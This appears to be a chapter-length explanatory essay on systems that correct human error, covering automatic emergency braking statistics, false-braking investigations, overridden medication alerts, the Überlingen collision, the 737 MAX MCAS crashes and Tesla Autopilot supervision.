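The ratio for cars with AEB is half the ratio for cars without it, so the estimated reduction is 1 − 1/2, or 50 per cent. If the cars with AEB had travelled twice as far, both of their counts would have doubled to 200 and the estimate would not change. In practice, researchers estimate the ratio with a regression that also adjusts for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

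The method assumes that AEB does not change how often a car is struck. If cars with AEB sometimes brake for no reason and are struck from behind more often as a result, the method would overestimate the benefit of AEB. For example, 10 extra crashes of this kind would raise the control count from 100 to 110 and the estimated reduction from 50 to about 55 per cent.

The best check on this comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. In *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), PARTS calculated crashes per mile directly from odometer readings for two models from each of nine carmakers. Cars with AEB struck others 50 per cent less often per mile than cars without it. Quasi-induced exposure gave a similar figure, 48 per cent, for the same cars.

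Cars with AEB were also struck from behind 6 per cent less often per mile (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 10). A second analysis, of individual vehicles, gave a wider interval, from 14 per cent less often to 3 per cent more often. These results are relevant to the dispute over the American braking standard, in which neither side had data on false braking. Cars without AEB were struck from behind about 0.44 times per million miles and struck others about 0.22 times. Even if AEB made cars 3 per cent more likely to be struck, it would prevent about eight crashes for each one it added.

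That is reassuring about existing cars, but it doesn't measure false braking. PARTS had no data on mileage by driver age, so careful driving by owners could be masking some harm. The cars were also from model years 2018 to 2023, and the new standard may require later cars to brake earlier.

### What PARTS found

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) is based on data from 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 and police reports from 16 states. The table gives the estimated reductions, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

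| System | Crashes it should prevent | All severities | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Striking a vehicle from behind | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist with the front of the car | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2), injury crashes only | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
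| Lane-departure warning alone | Leaving the road, with no other vehicle involved | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
| Warning and lane-keeping assistance | The same | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
| Warning, lane-keeping assistance and lane centring | The same | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

Automatic emergency braking can reduce injuries by preventing a crash or by making it less severe, and the PARTS study cannot separate the two effects. The reduction is smaller for fatal and serious crashes, probably because more of these involve very high speeds or drunk drivers. Fatal crashes were too rare to estimate the effect on deaths alone.

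AEB has improved, reducing striking crashes by 45.5 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023 (the study's own summary gives 44 and 53). The later figure depends partly on an assumption, because so few recent cars lack AEB that PARTS had to extend a trend from older cars to estimate how recent ones would have performed without it. Once every new car has AEB, researchers will have no comparison group and will have to compare better systems with worse ones. These data do not allow that, because PARTS combines models from at least three carmakers in every category to keep each company's results secret.

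According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, every participant must agree before PARTS acts, so a single carmaker can block a study. The US transportation department pays for the work, and MITRE, a non-profit organisation, carries it out.

### Where AEB helps less

AEB helps older drivers less than younger ones. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) quotes crash reductions of 52.3 per cent for drivers under 25 and 35.3 per cent for those aged 75 or over. PARTS suggests that older drivers may more often meet situations that AEB handles badly, such as a car cutting in ahead, but calls this speculative. Pedal errors may also contribute, since pressing the accelerator can cancel the braking.

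The 2026 report also gives the share of cars with AEB among striking and struck cars in different conditions. PARTS does not present these shares as a measure of effectiveness, but a rough calculation from them implies a reduction of about 58 per cent on dry roads, 54 on wet roads, 25 on snow or slush and 22 on ice or frost. The reduction is about 58 per cent on straight roads and 43 on bends. These figures are probably all too high because they do not adjust for the age of the car or the driver, so the differences between them are more informative than their levels.

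The result on ice is weak because a car must start braking much earlier there. To avoid hitting a stationary car, a car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 9 m/s² must start at least 0.8 seconds before the predicted impact. On a surface that allows only 2 m/s², it must start at least 3.5 seconds before. A system designed for dry roads will brake too late on ice, but always allowing for ice would make it brake far too early on dry roads.

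Pedestrian AEB has a much smaller effect than AEB for cars, although all six cars in NHTSA's 2023 track tests avoided a standing dummy in daylight. Real pedestrians often appear suddenly or in the dark, and many cars in the crash data have older systems than those tested. The 2026 report highlights crashes with people aged 15 to 19, in which 29.3 per cent of the cars had pedestrian AEB, compared with about 25 per cent for all ages. The share for people aged 65 and over was nearly as high, at 28.8 per cent, and is statistically stronger because it is based on twice as many crashes, though PARTS had no control group for either age group.

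### Warning compared with steering

A lane warning alone had no significant effect, while a system that also steers had a small one. This is weak evidence that a car should act rather than warn, because the confidence intervals overlap and the study recorded only what the factory fitted, not whether drivers left it on. If half of the drivers with the warning had switched it off, a 4 per cent effect among the rest would look like 2 per cent.

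Rear-end crashes provide better evidence. Jessica Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, estimated in 2017 that a collision warning alone reduced these crashes by 27 per cent, and a warning with automatic braking reduced them by 50 per cent. A warning can evidently work if the driver is able to respond, and adding automatic braking nearly doubles the reduction.

In another study, Cicchino and David Zuby found that 34 per cent of drivers in lane-drift crashes were asleep or otherwise incapacitated. A warning might wake some of them, but steering the car back once does little for a driver who stays asleep, because the car will soon drift again. For such drivers, a designer would need a system that can bring the car safely to a stop, which requires giving the system much more control than a brief steering correction does.

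The control crashes, in which the car is hit from behind, are also a worse comparison for lane systems than for AEB. Cars tend to run off the road on fast rural roads, but they are usually hit from behind in traffic. Owners who do a lot of rural driving will therefore run off the road more often and be hit from behind less often, whether or not their cars have lane systems.

### Electronic stability control

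Electronic stability control (ESC), an earlier system that Mercedes-Benz and the supplier Bosch introduced in 1995, had already prevented many crashes in which a car leaves the road. It helps a driver who takes a bend too fast or swerves and starts to skid. ESC compares the angle of the steering wheel with the car's rotation. If the car is turning less or more than the driver is steering, ESC corrects its path by braking individual wheels, which a driver cannot do with a single brake pedal, and usually also reduces engine power.

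Anders Lie, Claes Tingvall and colleagues (2004) evaluated ESC in Sweden with a form of induced exposure, using rear-end crashes on dry roads as the control. They estimated that ESC reduced other crashes by 22 per cent overall (±21 percentage points) and by 38 per cent on ice and snow (±26 percentage points). With more data, NHTSA estimated in 2007 that ESC reduced single-vehicle crashes by 34 per cent for cars and 59 per cent for sport utility vehicles. The agency required ESC on all new light vehicles from September 2011.

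ESC did so much better than lane-keeping assistance partly because the driver's intention is far easier to identify. A driver in a skid is still steering, and the wheel shows the intended direction, whereas a lane-keeping system has to infer whether the driver means to leave the lane. ESC also carries out the driver's command instead of opposing it, so drivers have little reason to resist it or switch it off.

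However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to lane-keeping assistance. American law required ESC on every new car by the 2015 model year, the first in the PARTS data, so lane-keeping assistance could prevent only the crashes that ESC had not already prevented.

### Partial automation

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with lane centring, which steers continuously. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that it prevents more crashes than systems that intervene only in an emergency, although in principle it could stop emergencies from developing. The institute's president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats.

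Any benefit from partial automation would be hard to find in crash totals. Drivers use it mainly on motorways, and American interstates carried 26 per cent of all miles driven in 2021 but had only 10 per cent of crashes. Even if drivers used the system on every interstate mile and it prevented half of the crashes there, total crashes would fall by 5 per cent.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, therefore looked separately at motorways and similar roads. At first sight, the results for the Nissan Rogue favoured partial automation. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance systems, rear-end crash rates were

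- 49 per cent lower with a collision warning and AEB,
- 54 per cent lower when the car also had adaptive cruise control, and
- 62 per cent lower when it had Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist.

But the advantage of ProPILOT Assist was just as large on roads with a limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, where drivers would seldom use it. Something else about these cars or their owners must have caused much of the difference. Headlights may be one cause, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and the gap in crash rates was widest in the dark.

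An earlier insurance study of BMW cars had found that claims for damage to other people's property were 13 per cent lower with AEB and 25 per cent lower when the car also had adaptive cruise control. Cicchino found that BMW had given the second group a better AEB system, with a camera as well as radar. She could not separate the two effects, so she examined only lane-departure crashes and found that partial automation made no significant difference to them.

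These cars are from model years 2013 to 2019. Newer systems may be better, though more recent figures give little sign of it. In the November 2025 PARTS study, cars with lane centring did about as well as those with only lane-keeping assistance, although some of the cars with lane centring lacked full partial automation. Lennox and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on which crashes partial automation should prevent. Without that agreement or a record of when the system was on, crash data can rule out a very large benefit but not a modest one.

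Some of the benefit may also be lost because drivers pay less attention when they supervise a machine. Fully driverless cars do not depend on such supervision. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities.

### What drivers switch off

Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, recorded the settings of more than 2,000 cars that owners had brought to dealerships around Washington, DC, for servicing. They included only systems that remember their last setting, so if a system was off, somebody had turned it off and left it off.

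| System | Share of cars with the system on |
|---|---|
| Front crash prevention | 94% |
| Lane-departure warning or prevention | 87% |
| Visual speed warning | 70% |
| Audible speed warning | 14% |

Eight years earlier, only 51 per cent of drivers had kept their lane systems on, according to The Brake Report. A change in design probably explains much of the increase. Kelley Blue Book reports that drivers in both the old and new studies were more likely to turn off systems that beep, and that carmakers have moved towards vibration. Many newer systems also steer the car back instead of only warning the driver. The early lane warnings may therefore have failed partly because designers underestimated how readily annoyed drivers would turn them off.

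People may leave a system on without liking it or acting on it. Some drivers may not know how to change the setting, and systems controlled through a menu were on more often than those with a button. Drivers can also leave a visual speed warning on because it is easy to ignore. Even so, a weaker warning can do more good if more drivers keep it on. Suppose that a sound reduces speeding by 20 per cent and a light reduces it by 5 per cent. If 14 per cent of drivers keep the sound on and 70 per cent keep the light on, the sound reduces total speeding by 2.8 per cent and the light by 3.5 per cent.

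Speeding is also usually a deliberate violation rather than a slip, so many drivers will see an alert about it as nagging. The European Union has dealt with this by requiring all new cars since July 2024 to have speed assistance that drivers can turn off only until the next start. A check at a dealership would therefore find nearly every system on, even in cars whose owners turn it off on every journey. To measure use, a carmaker would have to record how long the system stays on while the car is moving.

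### Overridden medication alerts

Hospitals have long recorded how doctors respond to software warnings, a kind of record that carmakers lack. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against the patient's medical record and may warn of an allergy, a dangerous drug combination or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. The software then stores whether the doctor changed the order or overrode the alert.

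Doctors override most of these alerts. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research and found override rates between 49 and 96 per cent. Tahmina Nasrin Poly and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46 to 96 per cent. For alerts about drug interactions alone, Felisberto and colleagues (2024) put the average at about 90 per cent.

An override rate cannot establish that most of the alerts are wrong. In the earlier example of a system that checks 10,000 decisions, 490 of the 670 alerts were false. A perfect user would override those 490, or 73 per cent. A careless user who overrode 73 per cent of alerts at random would correct only about 48 of the 180 real errors the system flagged.

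An alert can also be correct without justifying a change to the prescription. Two drugs may interact, but the patient may have taken both safely for years, or may need both enough to justify the risk. Sometimes the doctor keeps the order and adds a blood test to watch for harm. The software records this as an override, even though the alert made the patient safer.

Overrides have to be reviewed individually to find out whether they are justified, because an average override rate does not separate appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones. Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) reviewed 2,448 overridden alerts in intensive care and judged about 82 per cent of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. On these figures, inappropriate overrides were less than a fifth of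 the total but accounted for more than half of this harm.

Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) found an even sharper contrast among doctors who treated outpatients. The doctors overrode 77 per cent of allergy alerts and 78 per cent of alerts about kidney function. After reviewing a sample of patient records, the researchers judged 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12 per cent of the kidney overrides. Reviewers can misjudge decisions when they work from records, as the Nigerian study of AI advice suggests, but such errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 80 points. A hospital that removed its most overridden alerts would treat both kinds the same way, although the allergy alerts need to be more selective and the kidney alerts harder to dismiss.

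## Accident investigations and recalls

Crash totals and override rates can show that a system for correcting human error helps less than its designers hoped, but seldom why. Accident investigators reconstruct a single event from recorders, wreckage and interviews, sometimes second by second. Their reports on cars, trucks and airliners describe four types of failure, and the worst accidents combine several.

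| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sensing | The system misreads the situation | A truck brakes for an overpass |
| Wrong error model | The designer misjudges which mistakes people make, or how these look in the data | A car treats a hand on the wheel as proof that the driver is watching the road |
| Unclear authority | Nobody has settled whose decision counts | A controller and a cockpit device give a pilot opposite orders |
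| Reliance on a person to correct the corrector | The design is safe only if someone notices the system's mistake and stops it in time | Pilots have seconds to disable a system they have never heard of |

### Trucks that brake for bridges

An overpass near Louisville, Kentucky, can make southbound trucks on Interstate 71 brake unnecessarily, according to Daimler Truck North America's *Detroit Assurance Kentucky Interstate 71 Road Hazard* (2025), a letter to owners. The company asked the state to deal with the feature of the overpass that the sensors misread, and advised drivers to avoid the place until that was done. The letter said that drivers who still go that way are least likely to have trouble in the far-right lane, and should be ready to override the brakes in the other lanes. Daimler's engineers thought other makers' systems would probably react too.

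This is a sensing error. Designers of automatic emergency braking (AEB) assume that a driver who isn't braking for an obstacle hasn't noticed it. If the obstacle doesn't exist, an attentive driver won't brake either, so the system can't detect its mistake from the driver's behavior.

Truckers have blamed unnecessary automatic braking on overpass shadows, guardrails on bends and, as the trade publication Trucking Dive reports, overhead signs. Guardrails can trigger braking because, on a bend, they lie straight ahead of the truck. If the bend has a radius of 300 metres and the guardrail is 3 metres to the side, the distance straight ahead to the guardrail is about 42 metres. At 90 km/h, the truck would cover that in 1.7 seconds. A truck that can brake at 6 m/s² must start braking 2.1 seconds before it would reach a stationary object, so a system that assumed the truck would go straight on would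 brake at once. To avoid this, the system has to estimate the road's curve and ignore objects outside the lane.

NHTSA opened its Freightliner investigation in May 2023 with 18 complaints. By October 2025 it had 347 reports, and the agency moved to a more thorough stage called an engineering analysis. According to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), 24 of these reports involved a crash and one involved a death. Daimler replied that the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by 5 mph (8 km/h).

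The investigation also found that Daimler trucks with a system called Wabco OnGuard had significantly fewer claims than trucks of the same models and years with Daimler's own Detroit Assurance system, whose several versions had similar failure rates. Much of the false braking therefore seems to come from the design of the system and not from the road. This is some evidence for NHTSA's side of the argument over the American braking standard, in which carmakers described false braking as a by-product of earlier braking. But OnGuard may also miss more real dangers. Complaints would hardly reveal this, because drivers who brake for a danger themselves have little reason to report that the system did nothing.

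NHTSA relies on investigations like this one to address most false braking, and they are slow. In April 2026, almost three years after the investigation opened, the agency asked Daimler in *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) what false-positive rate the system had to meet, which driver actions override it, and whether a driver whose foot is already on the accelerator must first release the pedal.

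### Complaints about cars

NHTSA has investigated similar complaints about Honda and Tesla cars. CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported* gives the totals for the Honda CR-V and Accord as of April 2024. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) gives the figures for two other Honda models, and its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) gives those for Tesla.

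| Vehicles | Number investigated | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Reports alleging a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks, 2017–22 | 250,000 | 347 | 1.4 | 24 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–22 | About 3 million | 2,876 | 1.0 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–23 | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | About 25,900 | 37 | 0 |

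Tesla's cars had by far the most reports per vehicle, but none involved a crash, while 7 per cent of the reports about trucks did. This is partly because the Tesla complaints concerned adaptive cruise control and Autopilot rather than AEB. These systems typically slowed the car by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often on sunny roads with shadows across them, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator and carried on. Truckers may also report only the more serious events.

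NHTSA closed the Tesla investigation in June 2026 without requiring any action. It had received 314 complaints by February 2022, when the investigation began, compared with 45 in 2024 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates in early 2022 that were meant to reduce the braking, but NHTSA also noticed that complaints coincided with publicity about the problem, so they may have fallen because the cars improved, because owners lost interest, or both. The agency adds that it is not ruling out a defect by closing the case.

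Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the limits of its AEB. Many of those customers said that a dealer could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. The system may have braked as Honda designed it to, but an unnecessary stop is still a false intervention. Calling it normal also makes it less likely that anyone will count it as one.

Some recalls involve a simpler fault, a working sensor with the wrong settings. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports that the truck maker Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks in late 2026. In the defective trucks, the software did not save the radar's position properly and reverted to a default too far to the left, so the truck could brake for a stationary or slow vehicle in the next lane. Paccar estimated that 0.1 per cent of the recalled trucks, or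 about six, had the defect, but it already had eight warranty claims. Either some trucks had more than one claim or the estimate is too low.

A badly positioned radar can also cause missed interventions. Altec recalled 55 of its work vehicles because it had moved the radar without recalibrating it, which could delay braking, according to FleetOwner's *Recall Roundup*. Daimler Truck North America's *Freightliner and Western Star Brake Light Illumination* (2025) describes another recall, in which AEB could in some circumstances slow a truck without turning on its brake lights. A false intervention does more harm if the driver behind gets no warning, so AEB on such a truck would need stronger evidence of danger before braking.

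### Opposite orders over Lake Constance

Drivers can usually stop false braking by pressing the accelerator, but it was unclear whether the pilots flying over Lake Constance on the night of 1 July 2002 should override their collision-avoidance system or the air traffic controller. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were at 36,000 feet on crossing courses. The Zurich controller, who was working alone, noticed this late.

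Both aircraft had TCAS, a device meant to correct such a mistake when a controller or crew has let two aircraft get too close. The units on the two aircraft exchange signals and choose opposite directions, so that one crew hears an order to climb and the other an order to descend. The designers assumed that both crews would obey. The last 43 seconds went as follows, by the times in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' report:

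- At 21:34:49 the controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic.
- At 21:34:56 TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, one pilot said "It says 'climb'", and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending.
- At 21:35:03 the controller, who did not know about the TCAS orders, told the Tupolev again to hurry its descent.
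- At 21:35:24 TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster.
- At 21:35:32 the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

An early press account, AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), puts the controller's order just after the first TCAS order. In the official sequence, the controller's order came seven seconds before the TCAS order. This makes the crew's choice easier to understand, because they had already begun to follow the controller when TCAS issued the opposite instruction.

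Either TCAS or the controller could have kept the aircraft apart, but only if both crews had followed the same one. BFU concluded, in a passage quoted in MiGFlug's aviation blog post *Überlingen*, that the collision would not have happened if both crews had obeyed TCAS. It would probably also have been avoided if both had ignored TCAS, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the descending Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

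The rules did not specify whether the pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. According to Albright (2012), US regulations clearly put TCAS first, but those of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, did not address the conflict. The TCAS pilot's guide called the device a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first. Aviation Safety Network's list of causes, drawn from the official report, includes incomplete and partly contradictory rules and the Swiss air traffic company's long tolerance of leaving one controller alone at night.

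The BFU argued that the only acceptable procedure was for crews to follow TCAS immediately and then tell the controller. A crew that stopped to discuss the instruction could run out of time to avoid the other aircraft. ICAO made this procedure the rule in November 2003.

The new rule did not fully solve the problem. Near Bern in 2011, a Germanwings airliner and another aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles (1.1 km) horizontally. One of the two crews had followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigators' report that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum. A later version of TCAS depends less on crews obeying, because it is better able to reverse its order to one aircraft when the other crew does the opposite of what it was told. This change corrects the error model as well as the rule,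 since designers now have evidence that some crews will disobey.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Giving the machine priority makes sense only if the machine is usually right or a person can stop it when it is wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made it easier in some manoeuvres for a pilot to pull the nose up too far, towards a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counteract this. It tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) became too large.

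The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could not distinguish an approaching stall from a normal climb. Each activation could tilt the tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. A pilot could stop and reverse the movement by pressing the trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would start again five seconds after the pilot let go if the sensor reading was still too high.

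Boeing's safety assessment therefore depended on pilots recognising an MCAS malfunction as runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the tail keeps moving by itself, and countering it within a few seconds. Flying reports that Boeing gave pilots no specific training on MCAS for this reason. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* discusses Boeing's rejection of an indicator light for MCAS. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation.

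On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high.

1. The captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and alerts appeared because the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about speed and altitude.
2. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS became active and pushed the nose down.
3. The captain raised the nose with the trim switches, and MCAS lowered it again. This happened more than 20 times.
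4. He handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to undo each push. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The pilots could have disabled MCAS at any time with two cutout switches. A different crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before, after several activations, and landed safely. Boeing's assumption was therefore true of some crews, but a safety assessment can rely on it only if it is true of nearly all crews.

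In Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the crew of a second MAX knew about MCAS from an emergency directive issued after the first crash. They used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The prescribed remedy depended on the crew acting before the aircraft reached such a speed.

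The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, examined the assumption about pilots. Its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests moved the tail as MCAS would but did not simulate a failed sensor, which also sets off the shaking column and the disagreement alerts. Boeing had therefore measured how pilots respond to a single fault, while the real crews had to find that fault among many alarms. According to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, allowed companies to make such assumptions and did not clearly explain how to consider several alerts at once.

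This criticism holds regardless of how well the crews flew, because Boeing had to plan for the crews that airlines actually employ, even if a better crew would have saved either aircraft. The NTSB stated that it did not analyse the pilots' actions in its recommendations.

The agency made seven recommendations, including that the tests should cover every alert a failure might cause. According to FAA (2021), a summary of the MAX's return to service, the FAA issued an emergency directive after the first crash and prohibited flights after the second. Airlines could fly the MAX again only with changed software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree too much. It acts once for each high reading instead of repeatedly, and it can no longer push harder than a pilot can pull. Pilots must also train in a simulator for an MCAS failure. Comparing the two sensors would probably have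 prevented both accidents by itself, since only one sensor was wrong each time.

### Supervising Autopilot

Pilots of the 737 MAX had to correct a system they hardly knew about, whereas Tesla drivers know they are supposed to supervise Autopilot. This partial automation can compensate when a driver briefly drifts or is slow to brake, but Tesla still requires drivers to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. Because people predictably stop watching, the car needs a second corrective system to remind them.

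In the early fatal crashes, that second system monitored attention mainly by detecting slight force from the driver's hands on the steering wheel. In 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S hit the side of a lorry crossing the road. The driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for not giving way, the car's driver for relying too much on automation, and Tesla's design for permitting such long periods of disengagement. In 2018, in Mountain View, California, a Model X steered out of its lane and accelerated into a concrete barrier while its driver was probably playing a game on his phone.

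The NTSB concluded that force on the wheel is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. The car's design used the wrong error model. It checked for force on the wheel, which often goes with watching the road, when the mistake that matters is failing to watch. In 2017 the agency recommended that manufacturers find a better measure and prevent drivers from using driver-assistance systems on roads the systems were not designed for.

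NHTSA, which can order recalls, opened its own investigation in August 2021, after more than a dozen Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles. It examined 956 crashes and found patterns in 467, according to InsideEVs:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road where there was little grip, for example in the wet.
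- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that in 78 crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer in time. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car covers 156 metres in five seconds. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 140 metres to stop, so an average reaction would have been fast enough at that speed.

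The 111 accidental disengagements are a different problem. Autopilot treated a movement of the wheel as a decision to take over, when the driver may only have nudged it. Nobody was then steering, but the driver believed the car was. This is another case of the identification problem. The same movement can be deliberate or accidental, so Tesla returned control to the driver on weak evidence that the driver wanted it.

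In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. According to NHTSA, Tesla accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls may be insufficient in some circumstances, but AutoInformed reports that the company did not agree with the agency's analysis. The remedy was a software update that added controls and alerts to keep drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that 2,002,587 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.6 per cent) had received the update by July 2025.

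That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it measures only how many cars have the update. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. At the same time, it opened another inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes of updated cars and concerns from its own preliminary tests. Tesla had also said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. More reminders may not be enough, because drivers in the IIHS study of Autopilot learned to respond to the warnings before they escalated, without necessarily watching the road.

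### Ironies of Automation

Long before either case, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are badly placed to correct machines meant to compensate for human error. She was writing mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, where operators no longer controlled the process but monitored a computer that did. She observed that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate.

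She argues that people cannot watch for long when almost nothing happens, and cites research which found that attention drops within about half an hour. If the computer makes decisions faster or with more information than a person can, the person cannot check them in real time. She also argues that operators lose skills they don't use, yet have to take over when something is going wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary operation. And an automatic system can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so the operator discovers the problem late.

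The Autopilot crashes fit the first part of the argument closely, since the better the car drives, the longer the driver goes without needing to act. MCAS fits less well. It almost never activated in normal flight, so the pilots were not bored by supervising it and had no MCAS skill to lose. They struggled because they had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault in seconds. Some remedies for one problem would therefore not help with the other. For example, a camera that checks where a driver is looking would not have helped the Lion Air crew, who were paying close attention.

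Bainbridge suggested supporting the operators of automated systems with clear alarms for faults they would otherwise miss, displays that keep them informed, and regular practice at manual control. She also noted that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice on the job. The same reasoning supports the simulator sessions that MAX pilots now have to complete. Drivers get no comparable training, so car designers have to rely more on sensing, on limits to where the system works, and on a safe stop if the driver doesn't respond.

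### Mechanisms and rates

An accident investigation can establish that a failure mechanism exists, but it gives little idea of how often the failure will happen. Lion Air 610 showed that a single faulty sensor could bring down a MAX. In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. They had to assume how often sensors would fail and how many crews would cope, and the crash had just cast doubt on earlier beliefs about how well crews would cope. The FAA let the MAX keep flying under an emergency directive, and the second crash came about three months later.

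Recall files have the same weakness. NHTSA's 347 reports on Freightliner trucks don't include the number of miles driven, and nobody knows what share of false activations drivers report. The 13 fatal Autopilot crashes don't show whether the same drivers would have had fewer fatal crashes if they had steered themselves. Crash statistics have so far shown no clear extra benefit from partial automation.

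Defenders of correcting systems reply that prevented accidents don't get reported. When NHTSA proposed to delay the braking standard, its head, Jonathan Morrison, said that AEB "prevents countless crashes", according to Land Line. The crash statistics from PARTS allow a rough estimate. Cars without AEB struck others about 0.22 times per million miles, and AEB halved that rate. If the 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports under investigation each cover 37 miles a day and their AEB is about average, it prevents more than 400 such crashes a year. Owners and Honda together reported three crashes from false braking across several model years. Even if only one in a hundred of those crashes was reported to NHTSA, the system would still have prevented far more crashes than it caused.

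The reply is a good reason to keep AEB, but not to accept false braking that a better design would avoid. The comparison between the two truck systems suggests that such a design is possible. The reply also can't be extended to heavy trucks without data on trucks, which take longer to stop and do more damage in a crash.

Near accidents can supply some of the missing evidence if someone reports them fully and acts on the report. Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board almost collided after a controller contradicted TCAS. Japan's investigators asked ICAO to clarify the rule, but they published their report eleven days after Überlingen. The Lion Air crew that landed safely the day before the crash reported the faulty speed and altitude readings but not the shaking column or the cutout switches, so the mechanics worked on the readings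 and released the aircraft for its last flight.
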